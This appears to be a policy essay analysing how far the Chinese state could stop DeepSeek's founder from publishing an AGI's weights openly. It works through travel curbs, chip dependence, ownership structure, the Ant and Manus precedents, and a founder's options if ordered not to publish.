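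Article 18 of the Company Law provides for Party organisations in companies and requires companies to support their activities. The Party's constitution calls for such an organisation wherever at least three full members work. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company like DeepSeek, a branch is supposed to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, so it has no formal veto over a release. The branch could still tell officials what the company was planning and tell the company what officials thought.

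### Travel, chips and money

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the government had begun requiring leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before travelling abroad. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) describes the aim as protecting trade secrets from the United States. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the controls started at DeepSeek earlier in the year and that companies were asking senior researchers to hand over their passports.

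These limits were informal at first, but regulations in force since 15 September let the authorities stop people they consider a threat to national technology security from leaving China. The government said the regulations were aimed at violations of export controls and technology trade rules, according to a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). A researcher who uploaded a restricted model without a licence would commit such a violation. Article 4 also bars citizens who harmed national security while overseas from leaving again for six months to three years after they return, and government departments decide who has done so, according to Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026).

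Later that month the limits were extended to some families. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of another Bloomberg report, says that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, including well-known start-up founders, now need permission even for short trips. None of this mentions open weights, and a lab can publish a model without anyone leaving the country. But the limits give the state leverage over the people who would decide whether to publish, and they make moving the company abroad much harder.

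Labs also depend on the government for computing power. In early 2026, after Trump had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing gave DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent conditional approval to buy a certain number, according to reporting cited in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* (Liu). The obvious alternative is Huawei, which has reason to stay on good terms with the government. ChinaTalk reports from the leaked transcript that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips. Cheung and Wang note that Liang estimated it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. By that estimate, the allocation was equivalent to roughly 4,000 Nvidia chips, or a fifth of the computing power DeepSeek had in May.

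Liang also said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", apparently meaning chips that American rules forbid it to buy. Buying such chips makes the company less dependent on Huawei but more dependent on Chinese officials, who could stop tolerating the trade at any time.

Companies that want outside money need further approvals. A Chinese company must register with the securities regulator to list at home and file with it to list abroad. Fan and Li reported in July that DeepSeek was preparing a listing and might apply within the year. Officials planned to require approval before companies such as Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance accept American capital, according to an April Bloomberg report cited in *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions*. The threat of a delayed approval would be effective, because officials wouldn't need to give open weights as the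 reason.

Officials could also investigate a company over something other than a release. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September that the internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, an American model. The inquiry may be entirely about data protection, but a lab under investigation would still hesitate to annoy the government with a release.

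### Ant and Manus

Jack Ma controlled more than half the votes in Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, when he spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. He accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" and said regulators were holding back innovation. Ant was preparing to raise about $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock-market listing ever. On 2 November, regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives and published draft rules that would limit Ant's online lending. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was to begin. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and that July regulators fined the company 7.12 billion yuan.

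Ma's speech was probably not the only reason. Ant arranged enormous numbers of loans while carrying little of the risk, and regulators had worried about this before the speech. But if they had planned to stop the listing for that reason, they waited until very late to do it. Neither Ant's wealthy backers nor Ma's voting control as founder protected the company, and Ma eventually lost that control.

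Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China and had already moved to Singapore when Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company for about $2 billion. Beijing then began a review. By late September 2026, according to InternetUA's summary, China had made Meta undo the deal and had also moved to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. Neither moving to Singapore nor having an American owner put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, presumably because Beijing still had influence over people and business in China.

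Both cases were about money and ownership, so they are imperfect guides to a free release. The state also had time to act, since it stopped Ant before trading began and could order Meta to give Manus back. Published weights can't be recalled, so officials would have to step in before the upload. Moonshot gave them 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing the weights. If a lab published on launch day, they would have no time unless an insider had told them or the law required approval first. This is a good reason to expect that, if Beijing becomes seriously worried, it will require approval in advance instead of relying on punishment.

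### Who owns DeepSeek

The 50-billion-yuan funding round that closed in June 2026 valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan. According to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan, or 40% of the round, and there had been earlier speculation that the state's main chip investment fund would lead it.

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a different state investor, took part in the round. *DeepSeek Completes First External Funding Round, Raising $7.4 Billion*, a summary on a news-sharing site, puts the fund's commitment at 1 billion yuan. That is 2% of the round and, at the reported valuation, 0.25% of the company. (36Kr's English page gives sums ten times too large, perhaps because of a mistake in converting *yi* (亿), a unit of 100 million, but the error doesn't affect the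 percentages.) Together, the outside investors put in about 30 billion yuan for 7.5% of the company. DeepSeek raised about as much again by November, so these stakes will have changed.

The form of the investment matters more than its size because it determines who can vote. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang runs, according to a report by The Information listed in Backlist's *DeepSeek reportedly raised $7.4B at a $50B valuation* (2026). The summary adds that they get financial information and priority in later rounds but no votes. Only the state fund can vote, because it invested in DeepSeek directly.

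This protects Liang's promise from investors. If DeepSeek had an AGI worth trillions of yuan as a closed product, Tencent and the other investors could not outvote him to stop its publication. The protection may weaken if the company goes public, depending on what rights the new shareholders get, and it doesn't stop Liang from changing his mind.

Founder control does not protect a firm from the state, and may make a release easier to stop, because officials would have to persuade only one man instead of a divided board. They would hardly need the fund's votes. A small state holding can still be useful. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The summary of DeepSeek's funding round mentions no board seat or veto, so the fund may have invested mainly to share in the profits and monitor the company.

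Liang told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails, in ChinaTalk's rendering. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, because the Party has so much coercive power over a small lab, and suggests that Liang wanted to assure investors he would manage their money carefully. That seems right, and even taken literally, the remark is about a rescue. The state can still give orders to a company that expects no rescue. Within weeks, the state fund provided its billion yuan, though as an investment rather than a subsidy.

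### How much room the firms have

The labs still have some influence over the rules they face. In 2023 the draft generative AI rules would have required all training data to comply with censorship, which could have set Chinese developers back by months. The final version dropped this requirement and applied the information controls only to output that reaches the public. *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article in The Star, quotes a lawyer who has represented Alibaba as saying that some influential technology companies have succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage. Lobbying may also help explain why the October export draft treats open releases leniently, although there is no direct evidence of that.

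Chinese companies have the most freedom to release models openly while officials are undecided, and trailing American labs helps keep officials undecided. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect American labs to encounter any extraordinary danger first, so Beijing may feel it can wait and still block a release in time. He adds that if a danger did appear, officials could require a specific fix, such as removing hazardous material from the training data, and then allow the release. Neither point would help a Chinese company as much if it built the world's first AGI, because there would be no American example to learn from and hardly anyone would know which fix was enough.

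DeepSeek also has the influence of a national champion. According to ChinaTalk, Liang has "somewhat settled into" that role, though he doesn't want to be openly part of a state-run industry. He told investors that DeepSeek buys Huawei chips mainly to support Chinese hardware. A government that needs DeepSeek to show that Chinese chips work has reason to listen to him, and punishing the country's most famous AI founder would frighten others. But being a national champion didn't protect Alibaba in 2020, and officials are restricting researchers' travel because they consider the researchers strategic assets. DeepSeek's national importance probably gives Liang more say over small decisions but less over whether to open-source AGI.

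The best counterargument is that the state may want openness more than the companies do. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries as founding members. Cheung and Wang see access to models as its main benefit, and open models have already provided much of that access. At the Supreme People's Court's roundtable in May, Gu Lingyun of Beijing University called open weights "digital infrastructure" with implications for sovereignty. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *从代码开源到权重开放*, likewise want China to turn open weights into infrastructure available to all, while keeping the technology under Chinese control.

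Companies also have commercial reasons to keep models closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 of a dispute inside Alibaba between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and managers, who prioritized API revenue. Nobody has reported that Beijing objected when Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. None of the laws discussed above plainly lets Beijing order a public release, but it could offer a reluctant company chips, contracts or a quick stock listing. The company might then keep its founder's promise because the government also wanted the release.

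That would last only as long as their interests matched, and the government could mean something different by openness than Liang does. It might be content to give an AGI to friendly governments under contract, or to publish last year's model.

### If the order came

A founder ordered not to publish could try to have the order reversed. Under Article 41 of the Export Control Law, a company that is refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final and can't be challenged in court. A private approach to senior officials would probably work better, especially for someone as prominent as Liang.

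Liang could also bargain with officials. DeepSeek would then most likely publish a smaller model than it had promised, delay the release, or remove the model's most dangerous skills first. If DeepSeek also ran the weakened model in its own service, Liang would technically have kept his word. Officials might let the company keep the full version for research.

Defying the order would be technically easy. V4-Pro's weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could upload in a little over 20 minutes. After that, the state could only punish the people responsible. Liang might accept punishment for himself, but his researchers and their families would also be at risk, and he has told investors that a stable team is DeepSeek's core interest. The company would also probably never publish another model.

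Leaving China first would be harder than it was for Manus. Besides the travel limits, outbound investment rules in force since July 2026 restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Taking the weights abroad would itself be an export. A founder would have to leave before the lab had anything the state considered worth keeping, and long before anyone knew whether the lab would reach AGI.

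He could resign, or tell the public why the model hadn't appeared. Resigning would not release the model, and the officials who blocked it could also tell him to keep quiet. DeepSeek might then announce a delay for further safety testing, and outsiders might never learn that officials had blocked the release.

His best chance of keeping the promise would come before any government order. DeepSeek could publish its methods and each intermediate model, much as it does now, so that every release was only a small step beyond the last. Officials would then have to choose an unremarkable release to block. If they blocked only the last one, other labs would already have most of what they needed to build the AGI.
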